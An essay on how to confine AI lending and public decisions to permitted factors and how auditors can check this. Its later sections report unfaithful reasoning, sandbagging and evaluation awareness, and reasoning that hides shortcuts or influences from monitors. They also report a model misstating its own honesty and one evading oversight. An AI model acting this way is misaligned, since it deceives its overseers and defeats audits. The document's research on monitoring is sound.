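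Christian and Mazor then let each model send a redacted version of the scenario to a fresh copy of itself. The copy cannot use a fact that is missing from its input. But the models made mistakes when they redacted scenarios themselves. GPT-4.1 always removed explicit statements of race and gender, yet when told to ignore them, it left in a gendered pronoun a third of the time. The original model could also overrule its copy. In a separate test on personal disputes, GPT-4.1 did so in about a fifth of cases, more often when the copy had sided against the user. A lender that uses this method should therefore take the copy's answer as the decision.

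Redaction removes what must not count, so it suits a list of forbidden factors. With a list of permitted factors, it makes more sense to copy out only what may count, which also leaves out details such as a stray pronoun. Copying is easy if the information is in a table. But if the applicant explains in the free-text box that she missed two payments while she was in hospital, a person or a program has to read her explanation to find the repayment history in it.

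### Filling in a form first

In a two-stage design, a language model reads the application and fills in a fixed form, and a second model decides from the form alone. The form might ask whether the applicant earns at least $35,000, whether her debts are below a quarter of her income, and whether she has made every payment in the past four years. The second model can be a logistic regression, a formula that adds up points for the answers and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the formula is

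log-odds of repayment = 1.5 + 0.6 × income + 0.5 × debt + 0.9 × payments

where each answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The applicant earns $38,000, owes $9,000 and has missed two payments, so her total is 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.6. That corresponds to a 6.9% probability of default, and with a cut-off of 10% she gets the loan.

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, built a system of this kind and used it to predict from credit reports who was at risk of defaulting on a loan secured against their home. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote ten yes-or-no questions and answered them for each report. Logistic regression then made predictions from the answers and was right 69.0% of the time. When Haiku predicted directly from the reports, it was right 50.7% of the time, about the same as chance, because it called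 77% to 85% of the borrowers risky.

The form accounts for only part of this result, because the logistic regression had learned from labelled examples, while the direct predictions used none. A form can also lose useful information. In sorting news articles by topic, Haiku scored 89.7% when it predicted directly and 81.3% with the form.

Butler and colleagues chose their questions by accuracy. Over 15 rounds, Haiku kept the questions that helped and proposed replacements for the rest, and only two of the original ten credit questions remained. A lender bound by a permitted list could run the same search, but it would have to restrict the topics of the questions. Otherwise the search could easily select a question about phones. *Rule Forest* (2025) uses a similar first stage and a simpler second one, in which many yes-or-no questions each get one vote.

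The form guarantees that two applicants with the same answers receive the same decision, but the answers can still depend on more than the permitted facts, because the model that filled in the form has read everything else too. The whole procedure is f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the step that fills in the form, and h may differ from r. If the applicant's typos lead the language model to misread her debts and answer "no" to the second question, her total falls to 2.1, her estimated probability of default rises to 10.9%, and the lender refuses her.

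Questions with checkable answers reduce this risk. A clerk can compare "earns at least $35,000" with a payslip, but a question such as "Does the applicant manage money responsibly?" would allow the applicant's tone to affect the answer again. Having the model answer one question at a time may also help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests, following earlier work on the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises people's ratings of the others. Researchers have found related effects in language models.

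Some evidence suggests that a model can disregard style when it has a narrow task. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examined a language-model system that scores written test answers. Spelling errors had no noticeable effect on the scores until more than 30% of the characters were wrong, and vocabulary had little or no effect. By contrast, the Gemma models in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues favoured error-free English when they decided on whole loan applications. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the narrower question may not explain the different results. A lender could test this by giving its own form-filling model clean and misspelled versions of the same letters.

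### Scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model puts both stages inside one trained model. The first part scores the input on a fixed set of named concepts, such as "low debt", and the last part decides from those scores. Researchers have mostly used these models on images, for example to identify a bird from scores for wing colour and beak shape. They often train the two parts together to minimise

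λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the final decision)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The second term rewards the first part for passing on anything that improves the decision, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

The scores can carry extra information because they are usually fractions between 0 and 1. Suppose two applicants both have low debt, and the model gives the iPhone user a score of 0.93 and the Android user 0.91. Both scores mean "low debt". But if the last part of the model has learned to count any score below 0.92 against the applicant, the loan decision depends on which phone the applicant uses.

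Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it using mutual information, I(u, v), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the outcome when

I(score, outcome) > I(true value of the concept, outcome)

They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those features covers. In training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in the score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that score would then change the recommendation in a way unrelated to how aggressive the tumour is.

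Leakage can account for most of a model's performance. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) used images of 158 classes of object, described by only 40 concepts. A program given the correct yes-or-no value for every concept names the right class about 12% of the time. Models that rounded their concept scores to yes or no before choosing a class reached 9% or 10%. Models that used the unrounded scores reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of a model with no bottleneck. Both types were right about the concepts at least 98% of the time, so checking concept accuracy would not have revealed the leakage.

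According to Parisini and colleagues, a model cannot leak extra information through its concept scores if developers train the concept stage separately from the decision stage and round each score to yes or no before passing it on. They also trace leakage to concept lists that are too short, too little weight on the concepts in training, and a final stage that cannot represent how the concepts combine. Developers who want to keep fractional scores can penalise the extra information during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty reduces leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage partly by retraining models on shuffled concept labels. These labels reveal nothing about the outcome, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information elsewhere. The paper found strong leakage in one common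 design.

Even a rounded answer may come from the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues also tested models that identify birds, most of which correctly identified at least 95% of the concepts in ordinary photographs. When one of a bird's features was artificially swapped for another, the models recognised the new feature only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They had probably memorised the usual features of each species. A lender's model could similarly recognise a type of customer and fill in the repayment history typical of that type. The phone would then affect even a plain "yes" or "no" about repayment. The lender can avoid this by taking the history from a credit record instead of having a model infer it.

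Some researchers think that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that lists of concepts are rarely complete, so the input usually contains information about the outcome that the concepts omit. A strict bottleneck then reduces accuracy, and the paper argues that a controlled amount of leakage can restore it while still letting people correct the concepts. This is a good argument for a bird classifier, but a list of permitted factors may be incomplete on purpose, like the one for health insurance premiums. A model that leaked information about illness through its score for age would let in information that the list is meant to exclude.

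### Training a model on the rule

A lender may prefer a single language model that reads everything but has been trained to follow a written rule, such as "decide only on income, existing debt and repayment history". Developers can show the model many applications decided by that rule and adjust it until it reproduces the decisions. Or they can have another model grade its answers against the rule and reward those that comply. Both methods change the model itself, whereas an instruction only adds text to its input.

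A permitted list makes the training examples fairly easy to produce. A developer can take one applicant's income, debt and repayment history, insert them into a hundred other people's letters, and require the same decision every time. Nobody has to say which differences between the letters should not matter. One way to impose this is to add a penalty to the training formula:

average error + λ × average of (f(x) − f(x′))²

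Here f is the probability of approval, and x and x′ are applications with the same permitted facts but different letters. The resampling used by Ravuru and Srivastava requires that the shortcuts be identified first.

Training a model to ignore facts gives a weaker guarantee than leaving them out. The penalty applies only to letters in the training set, so the tone of an unusual letter may still change the decision. The grader also has to compare decisions rather than read the model's reasons, because a model rewarded for not mentioning tone may learn only to leave it out of its explanations.

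### Editing what a model represents

Another method changes a model's internal workings while it runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried this after finding that warnings against discrimination were unreliable. They had language models screen real résumés for IT jobs, changing the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. In this simple set-up, the four open models showed racial gaps of at most about 2 percentage points.

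The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared in interview rates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

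Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the model transforms layer by layer. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction among these numbers. Text about men, for example, tends to lie further along some direction than text about women. To find such a direction, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for text about each of two groups, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the result to get a direction u of length 1. They also recorded the midpoint b between the two groups along u. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with

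v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose text about white people averages 3 along the race direction and text about Black people averages 1, so the midpoint is 2. If a résumé measures 2.8, the edit moves it to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and every piece of text.

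In all four open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios that signalled race by name, but the edit also worked when the only clue on a résumé was a link to a historically Black college. The edit had modest side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by between 0.10 and 3.71 points, and average acceptance rates in the settings that had shown no bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

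This method enforces a list of forbidden factors, because it removes attributes that someone has named. Karvonen and Marks covered only race and gender, with two groups for each, so religion would need its own direction. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if their applications mentioned a minority religion. A lender could not use this method on that model, because Anthropic does not give customers access to its activations.

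An engineer would also need separate directions for phone type and tone. Karvonen and Marks edited Gemma 3 12B and 27B, the same two models that favoured formal loan applications in the other study. There is little reason to expect that removing the race and gender directions would remove that preference. To enforce a permitted list by this method, an engineer would have to remove every direction except those for income, debt and repayment history, which would also remove much of what the model needs to read an application.

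### When a permitted factor differs between groups

A model that uses only permitted factors can still approve one group at a higher rate than another. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group have good repayment histories, and 40 of 100 in another. If the lender approves everyone with a good history and nobody else, it approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The lender has followed the restriction, because any two people with the same history got the same answer. To approve 50 from each group, it would have to refuse ten people with good histories in the first group and accept ten with poor histories in the second.

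Whether that difference is acceptable depends partly on where it came from. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) represents this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects. The paper uses the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which once admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department they did slightly better than men. Sex influenced admission through the choice of department. Someone who considers that influence fair can label department choice a "resolving" variable.

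The paper contrasts a sceptic, who objects to any influence of a protected attribute on the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, with a benevolent observer, who accepts any influence unless it passes through a factor labelled as a proxy. Choosing between them is like choosing between a permitted list and a forbidden list, except that the lists cover the routes by which a protected attribute affects a decision. In the loan example, a sceptic who treats repayment history as resolving would accept the 60% and 40% rates. Someone who thinks the histories differ because lenders used to charge one group more could refuse to treat repayment history as resolving, but then the remedy is to change the list, because confining the model more strictly to the existing one would leave both rates as they are.

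The sceptic's condition restricts the lender less than a permitted list does. Suppose that members of one religious group score two points lower for writing than other applicants with the same repayment history, because many of them write in a second language. If the lender uses the writing score, religion can influence the decision through a variable that is not resolving. In the paper's linear model, the lender can prevent this by dropping the writing score or by adding two points for members of the group. Adding the points requires the lender to ask about religion and keeps writing quality in the decision, which the three-factor list would prohibit. The condition also does not restrict factors that no protected attribute affects, so the lender might be free to use phone type.

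Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone cannot in general settle whether a predictor meets the sceptic's condition. They construct two causal graphs that produce exactly the same data, and the same predictor meets the condition in one and violates it in the other. The lender would have to defend its graph on other grounds, such as evidence about why people miss payments. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how often a real lender could defend its graph.

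### Combinations that pick out a group

A model can also combine permitted factors in a way that selects by group. Let r1 be 1 if an applicant's income is above some level and 0 otherwise, and let r2 be 1 if she has never missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Suppose r1 and r2 are always equal in group A and always unequal in group B, and half the applicants in each group have r1 = 1.

| Income (r1) | Payments (r2) | Group | Approve if r1 = r2 | Approve if both are 1 |
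|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | A | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | B | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | B | No | No |

The rule "approve if r1 = r2" uses only permitted factors, yet it accepts everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The factors identify the group only in combination. Checking them one at a time would not reveal this, because half of each group has a high income and half has a clean payment record.

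The rule is absurd as a way to lend money. It approves someone with a low income and missed payments, then refuses her if her income rises. A regulator can exclude it by requiring each factor to count in one stated direction, so that an improvement never hurts the applicant:

if r′ is at least as good as r on every factor, then g(r′) ≥ g(r)

The rule fails this test because a higher income turns approval into refusal when r2 is 0, and refusal into approval when r2 is 1. In a logistic regression, the lender can meet the requirement by giving every coefficient the stated sign. The formula in the form-filling example meets it because each "yes" adds to the log-odds of repayment.

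This requirement does not equalise approval rates. The rule "approve if both are 1" satisfies it but accepts half of group A and nobody in group B. The lender can still give each refused applicant a sensible reason, since she has either a lower income or a worse payment record than everyone it approved. The requirement also doesn't suit every factor. A lender might reasonably prefer someone who is repaying a small debt on time to someone who has never borrowed.

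Real groups rarely divide this neatly. But the more detailed the permitted facts are, the more a flexible model can do with them, as the pickup premiums in California suggest.

### What excluding information costs

A lender that sees the whole file can always ignore everything except the permitted facts. Any rule available to a lender restricted to r(x) is therefore also available to one that sees x, so for the same applicants

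best accuracy using x ≥ best accuracy using r(x)

The same holds for profit. Suppose 200 applicants have identical permitted facts, but 100 have Android phones and 100 have iPhones, and 12 of the Android users and 6 of the iPhone users will default. As before, each repaid loan earns the lender $100 and each default costs it $900. If the lender can't consider phone type, it treats the applicants as one group with a default rate of 9%, below its 10% cut-off, so it lends to everyone and earns 182 × 100 − 18 × 900 = $2,000. If it can consider phone type, it lends only to the iPhone users and earns 94 × 100 − 6 × 900 = $4,000, which is $2,000 more than it earns under the permitted list.

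Confining a model to the list does not always make its decisions worse. If only 9 of the Android users would default, both groups would be below the cut-off, and knowing the phone would change no decisions. The decisions also get no worse if the list is complete in Espinosa Zarlenga's sense, because the rest of the file then adds no information about the outcome. A complete list is unlikely in lending, as the German furniture shop's website facts suggest.

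The inequality compares rules on the same population, but a lender chooses its rule using past customers and applies it to new ones. Suppose cheap second-hand iPhones become popular, and the next year 12 of the 100 iPhone users default and 6 of the 100 Android users do. A lender still using last year's phone rule lends only to the iPhone users and loses 12 × 900 − 88 × 100 = $2,000. A lender that never used the phone earns $2,000 again. The best rule for the new year would lend only to the Android users, but the lender cannot know that in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava saw a gain of this type on the sentences with misleading shared words.

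Excluding a factor helps in this way only if that factor is a less stable predictor than the ones that remain. In a recession, people with good incomes might lose their jobs, so income would predict repayment less well. A lender restricted to three factors would then have few others to use instead.

Training may also fail to find the best rule. With thousands of variables and only a few hundred past loans, a model can easily fit coincidences, and a model with three variables has far fewer to fit. A lender can estimate how a permitted list affects predictions by training one model on the full file and another on only the permitted facts, using the same past loans, and comparing their results on loans from later years.

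## How can anyone check what a model relied on?

If a lender tells its regulator that its model uses only income, existing debt and repayment history, the regulator needs a way to check this. Courts have the same difficulty with officials, who sometimes decide for an improper reason and then give a proper one. Lawyers call the stated reason a pretext.

### The census question

In March 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. According to his memo, the Department of Justice wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in elections. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered whether that was his real reason.

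The Court began with the rules that shield officials from this kind of inquiry. An agency must disclose the basis for its action, but judges normally check that explanation only against the agency's own file. They may not reject a stated reason just because the agency might also have had others. They presume that officials acted properly, and they look into an official's actual thinking only if the challenger makes a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

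Ross's challengers succeeded because they obtained an unusually full record. The two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material, which showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director saw his task as finding "the best rationale", and tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office before anyone approached the civil rights lawyers. The request those lawyers eventually made drew heavily on contributions from Ross's own department. Five of the nine justices concluded that the voting rights reason seemed contrived, and they sent the decision back to him. A court that had read only the memo would have upheld the decision, since a different majority of the same justices found his stated reasoning reasonable.

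Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, also argues that the decision was wrong and that the statute doesn't forbid pretextual explanations. Even on the majority's view, a challenger needs documents that reveal the real reason, and there are no internal emails recording why a model refused someone.

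### An agency that doesn't know its own reasons

Ross presumably knew why he wanted the question, but an agency that follows a model's recommendation may not know why the model made it. Arvind Salem compares this problem to pretext in *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He argues that if the model considers a factor that Congress did not intend, an agency that follows the model also relies on that factor and has no way of knowing it. Many agencies buy their models under licence terms that often keep the design and training data secret.

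Courts can't read officials' minds either, so they check that the agency followed proper procedures. Salem thinks they should not settle for this with AI. Government doesn't have to rely on a model the way it has to rely on fallible people. Oaths and whistleblower protections also encourage officials to be candid, but nothing similar applies to a model.

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses scholars who argue that an agency should be able to defend a model with evidence that it designed and tested the model sensibly, because American law never required judges to see into officials' minds. The note accepts that such evidence may satisfy the letter of the law, but says it can fail to show which factors the model relied on. Suppose a statute requires a drug regulator to consider three factors, and the regulator gives its model data on all three. The model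 might still put 99.99% of its weight on two of them, or infer a fourth factor that the statute prohibits.

Design records can't exclude either possibility. But both works go too far when they treat the factors behind a model's decision as unknowable.

### Running the case again

An auditor can change one fact in a file, run the model again and see whether its decision changes. No court could run a similar test on Commerce Secretary Ross by returning him to his first week in office, removing the Justice Department's request and seeing whether he still wanted the citizenship question on the census. In Judulang's case, Justice Kagan had to imagine two versions of a man who differed only in the charge against him, but if a model had made the decision, a court could order the agency to run it on both versions.

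Suppose the lender's language model approves the applicant's own file, which lists an Android phone, in 9 of 20 runs, and the same file with an iPhone in 14 of 20. With so few runs, that gap could easily be due to chance. If the counts were 90 and 140 out of 200, the gap would almost certainly be real, and she could say that the Android phone cut her chance of a loan from about 70% to 45%. The same method can show when a model ignores income that the lender supplied.

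To rerun a decision, the lender must have kept the file, the instructions and the same version of the model. Suppliers often replace their models, and *Machine Rulemaking* notes that some systems keep learning while an agency uses them. If the model has changed since a refusal, testing the current version gives only indirect evidence about that refusal.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Reading a language model's written reasoning is quicker than running hundreds of altered files. Researchers check such reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint presumably caused the change, and a full account should mention it.

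Chen and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tried the same six kinds on 12 models that anyone can download. The answer changed to match the hint in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged this in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models usually mentioned a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79.4%), but much less often mentioned being told that they had chosen the same answer before (35.5%).

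The exact percentages are not very reliable. A second way of classifying the same replies gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were blunter. Still, even the best model failed to mention about one in ten influences.

The applicant may see even less, because lenders would normally send her only the conclusion. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answers.

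A loan file is more likely to contain a passing detail that could influence the decision than a hint that names the right one. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested such details on seven models. In one task, a model had to choose between two everyday options, such as two flights when the user had mentioned in passing that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. In another, it rated CVs, essays, poems or patients, and the details that shifted ratings included a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde. The researchers then gave the reasoning to another model, based on GPT-5, and told it exactly which detail to look for.

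In the everyday choices, this monitor detected only 16% of the decision changes that the detail caused. When the researchers instead ordered the models to act on the detail and conceal it, the monitor caught between 60% and 94% of the changes across four tasks, because the order tended to appear in the models' reasoning. So testing a model by telling it to hide a factor may make reviewers seem much better at catching accidental influences than they are.

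The study also tested instructions that a well-meaning developer might add. One told the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing, and another told it to open its reasoning with a confident phrase. These instructions cut detection from 16% to as little as 5%, but the details still changed the model's choices. A lender bound by a list of permitted factors would probably write a very similar instruction. Its model might then discuss only income, debt and repayment history in its reasoning, even if the applicant's tone still affected the result.

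Written reasoning is more informative when the model must work through several steps to use a factor. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland scattered the criticism of an airline across a chain of linked companies, detection rose from 12% to 51%. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) supports the general point with tests on eleven models, though only with simple hints. A model can react to lower-case typing or a formal tone without any such steps, so its written reasoning is least likely to reveal the influence of these factors.

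Reasoning can also contain false statements about itself. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate in stages to 36 million, repeatedly asserting that each figure was honest. One run is weak evidence, but over many runs the estimates varied with which side of the threshold would benefit the good cause. Betley and colleagues also had coding agents grade answers from a single model that were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled with the names of more capable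 models, and mostly gave no sign of having used the names.

Even full and accurate reasoning helps only a reader who can judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models grade another model's analyses of software security flaws, with the code and the correct answer provided. The jury graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

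### Penalising what the model writes

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally trained a model to write less about what it was doing. Google had a penalty for tricks that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly, and in one training run the penalty also acted on the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.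 The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

A regulator could create the same pressure by fining lenders whenever a model's reasoning mentioned an applicant's phone. Suppliers would then have an incentive to train models not to mention the phone, but the models might still rely on it. In July 2025 about forty researchers, some from leading AI companies, described the ability to monitor written reasoning as a fragile opportunity. TNW (2026) has since reported that when OpenAI's Astra model tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

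### The cost of an open-ended search

Reruns don't depend on what the model writes about itself, but the auditor has to decide which facts to change. Suppose she tests formal tone on 1,000 counterfactual pairs. In 70 of them only the formal version gets the loan, and in 40 only the casual version does. Formal tone therefore raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points. The test that Arcuschin and colleagues used gives

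(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900/110 ≈ 8.18

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. If tone was one of 5 factors on a list she had to check, the corrected threshold is 0.05/5, or 0.01, and the result passes. If it was one of 50 factors she thought might matter, the threshold is 0.001, and the same result fails.

She can make up for the stricter threshold with more pairs. If decisions continued to flip at the same rates, she would need these numbers to reach it:

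| Factors tested | Threshold | Pairs for each factor | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | about 810 | about 4,100 |
| 50 | 0.001 | about 1,320 | about 66,000 |

Most of the extra work comes from writing and running a separate set of altered files for every factor, and the stricter threshold adds little. These figures are minimums, since a real effect of this size would reach the threshold only about half the time.

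A more efficient approach is to do a rough search first, then test the most suspicious factor on new files. If the second round tests only tone, the ordinary 5% threshold applies, and 1,000 fresh pairs would have about an 80% chance of confirming a 3-point effect. But neither approach can find a factor nobody thought to test.

### Testing a whole list at once

An auditor can check whether a model follows a permitted-factor rule by putting one applicant's permitted facts into another person's file, a swap that a developer might also use in training. If the decision differs from the one the first applicant received, the model is relying on a factor that isn't permitted.

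A language model's decisions also vary by chance, so she needs a baseline. Suppose that running the identical file twice gives different decisions for 20 of 1,000 applicants, and swapping the rest of the file gives different decisions for 90 of another 1,000. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This is one test with one threshold, however many unlisted factors the files contain. She can find a breach without knowing whether the phone or the tone was responsible, though the lender would have to find that out to fix the model.

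The swap takes some care, because an applicant's letter may mention her debts or explain a missed payment, and the auditor has to carry those facts over. The auditor can test a forbidden list in a similar way by changing all the listed attributes at once and holding the rest of the file fixed. That would reveal reliance on religion or sex, but not on an unlisted factor such as the phone. The relevant-considerations doctrine has no closed list of permitted or forbidden factors, so an auditor applying it has to go back to testing factors one at a time.

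### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings, and might reveal a factor that the model's reasoning doesn't mention and an auditor wouldn't guess. Li and colleagues tried this on a version of DeepSeek as it analysed software for security flaws. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect whether the model's reasoning included a particular step, such as identifying a flaw. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 across steps, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that read only the text of the reasoning did about as well, so the probe may just have been detecting what the model had already written.

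Li and colleagues then removed the direction that the probe used to identify a flaw, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random direction. The p-value was 0.051 for this result and 0.034 for a second measure, which was whether the step disappeared from the reasoning. They count this as causal evidence, but neither result would be significant after correcting for two tests.

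In a second study, they gave models hints attributed to an authority. Another model could tell which answers had changed, but they couldn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes with seven kinds of internal analysis. They point out that this doesn't show that no such mechanism exists. So an auditor who looks for a "phone" direction in a lender's model and finds none can't certify that the model ignores phones. Interpretability seems more useful for suggesting factors that she can then check by rerunning files.

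Many outsiders couldn't do even that, because customers who rent a model usually can't see its activations or its full reasoning. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested Anthropic's models, they received only a summary of the reasoning, and so would any lender that monitored those models.

### Files that look like a test

A rerun shows how a model behaves during an audit, but the regulator wants to know how it treats real applicants. A points formula scores a file the same way in both settings, whereas a language model may process it differently if something about the file suggests a test. Developers take this possibility seriously. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic's recent reports describe its models as generally very honest, but list behaviour connected with such awareness among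 the exceptions.

If the model in the tone example recognised half the files as a test and disregarded tone in those, the measured effect would fall from 3 points to 1.5. If the total number of flips stayed at 110, the test statistic would fall from 8.18 to about 2.05 and the p-value would rise to 0.15, so the auditor would not report an effect. The model's reasoning might mention in some cases that it suspected a test, but the lack of any mention in the others would be only weak evidence that it didn't.

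Automatic editing can make files look odd. Arcuschin and colleagues generated an application in which Miguel Garcia mentioned a Hindu affiliation, a combination they acknowledge is unlikely. It is safer to start from real applications, change as little as possible and send them through the lender's normal system with its normal instructions. Realism can also affect the results. Karvonen and Marks found much larger racial gaps once they added details that a real employer would include.

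### Who should have to prove it?

If courts treated a model like an official, they would presume that it had relied on proper factors until the applicant showed otherwise. The reasons for that presumption don't apply well to models. The Supreme Court described inquiry into officials' motives as a substantial intrusion into another branch of government, but running a model on altered files doesn't require anyone to question an official. Justice Thomas feared that claims of pretext would lead to endless evidence-gathering, but a test can be limited to a fixed number of files.

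The applicant is also badly placed to prove what the model relied on, because she has one refusal letter while the lender has the model, its instructions and thousands of files. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the lender, provided the law requires something the lender can prove. No number of tests can show that a model never relies on an improper factor. But if a model always gives the same answer to the same file, and 300 randomly chosen swaps change no decisions, the lender can be 95% confident that such swaps would change fewer than 1% of its decisions. A regulator could set a tolerance of that kind. It should also choose the files and swaps itself, because a lender could otherwise pick an easy test.

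That burden would be reasonable under a permitted-factor rule, where a single test covers everything off the list, and under a forbidden-attribute rule, for the listed attributes. But under the relevant-considerations doctrine, a public body can't test every fact that a court might call irrelevant. It would be fairer to ask the challenger to name a factor and give some reason to suspect the model relied on it, such as a published finding about the same model. The public body would then have to run the test and disclose the result. If the factor did affect decisions, the body would have to justify its use by reference to the purpose of the body's power.

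Sometimes nobody can run the test, because the supplier has withdrawn the model or refuses to allow access. The side with the burden of proof then loses. Placing that burden on the lender or public body, rather than the applicant, gives it a strong reason to keep a working copy of the model and to insist on access for testing before it signs the contract.

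## Can the proper considerations be written down in advance?

If an auditor swaps everything that isn't on the permitted list and the decision changes, she records a breach, even though the new decision is sometimes better. Suppose an applicant earns $30,000, owes little and missed two payments in the past four years. Under the points formula in the form-filling example, she starts with 1.5 points and gets 0.5 for her low debts. Her total of 2.0 corresponds to an 11.9% probability of default, so a lender with a 10% cut-off refuses her. But she missed both payments during seven weeks in hospital after a car accident, and she caught up within a month of going home. If the lender overlooked the missed payments, her total would be 2.9 and her estimated probability of default 5.2%, so she would get the loan.

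A lender that may consider only income, existing debt and repayment history has to ignore the fact that an applicant missed payments because she was in hospital. A rule-maker could add hospital stays to the list, but the next applicant may have missed payments because her bank froze the wrong account, and the one after that because a relative was borrowing in her name. A critic of written lists can argue that the list will never be complete, because whether a fact counts, and in which direction, depends on the rest of the case, which nobody knows in advance.

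### Holism about reasons

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a general version of this view, which he calls holism about reasons, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). According to holism, a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. According to the opposing view, atomism, a feature that counts in favour once must count in favour every time.

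In one of Dancy's examples, someone has borrowed a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to give it back to him. If she finds out that he stole it from a library, the fact that she borrowed it from him no longer gives her that reason. A reason can also reverse. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

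Dancy distinguishes a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. In his example, the theft removes the ordinary reason for returning the book to the friend, and he calls a fact that does this a disabler. The hospital stay works in the same way. No lender would approve someone because she had been in hospital, but the stay keeps her missed payments from being much of a reason to refuse. A table of permitted factors has columns for reasons, but the rule-maker may never have thought to add columns for disablers.

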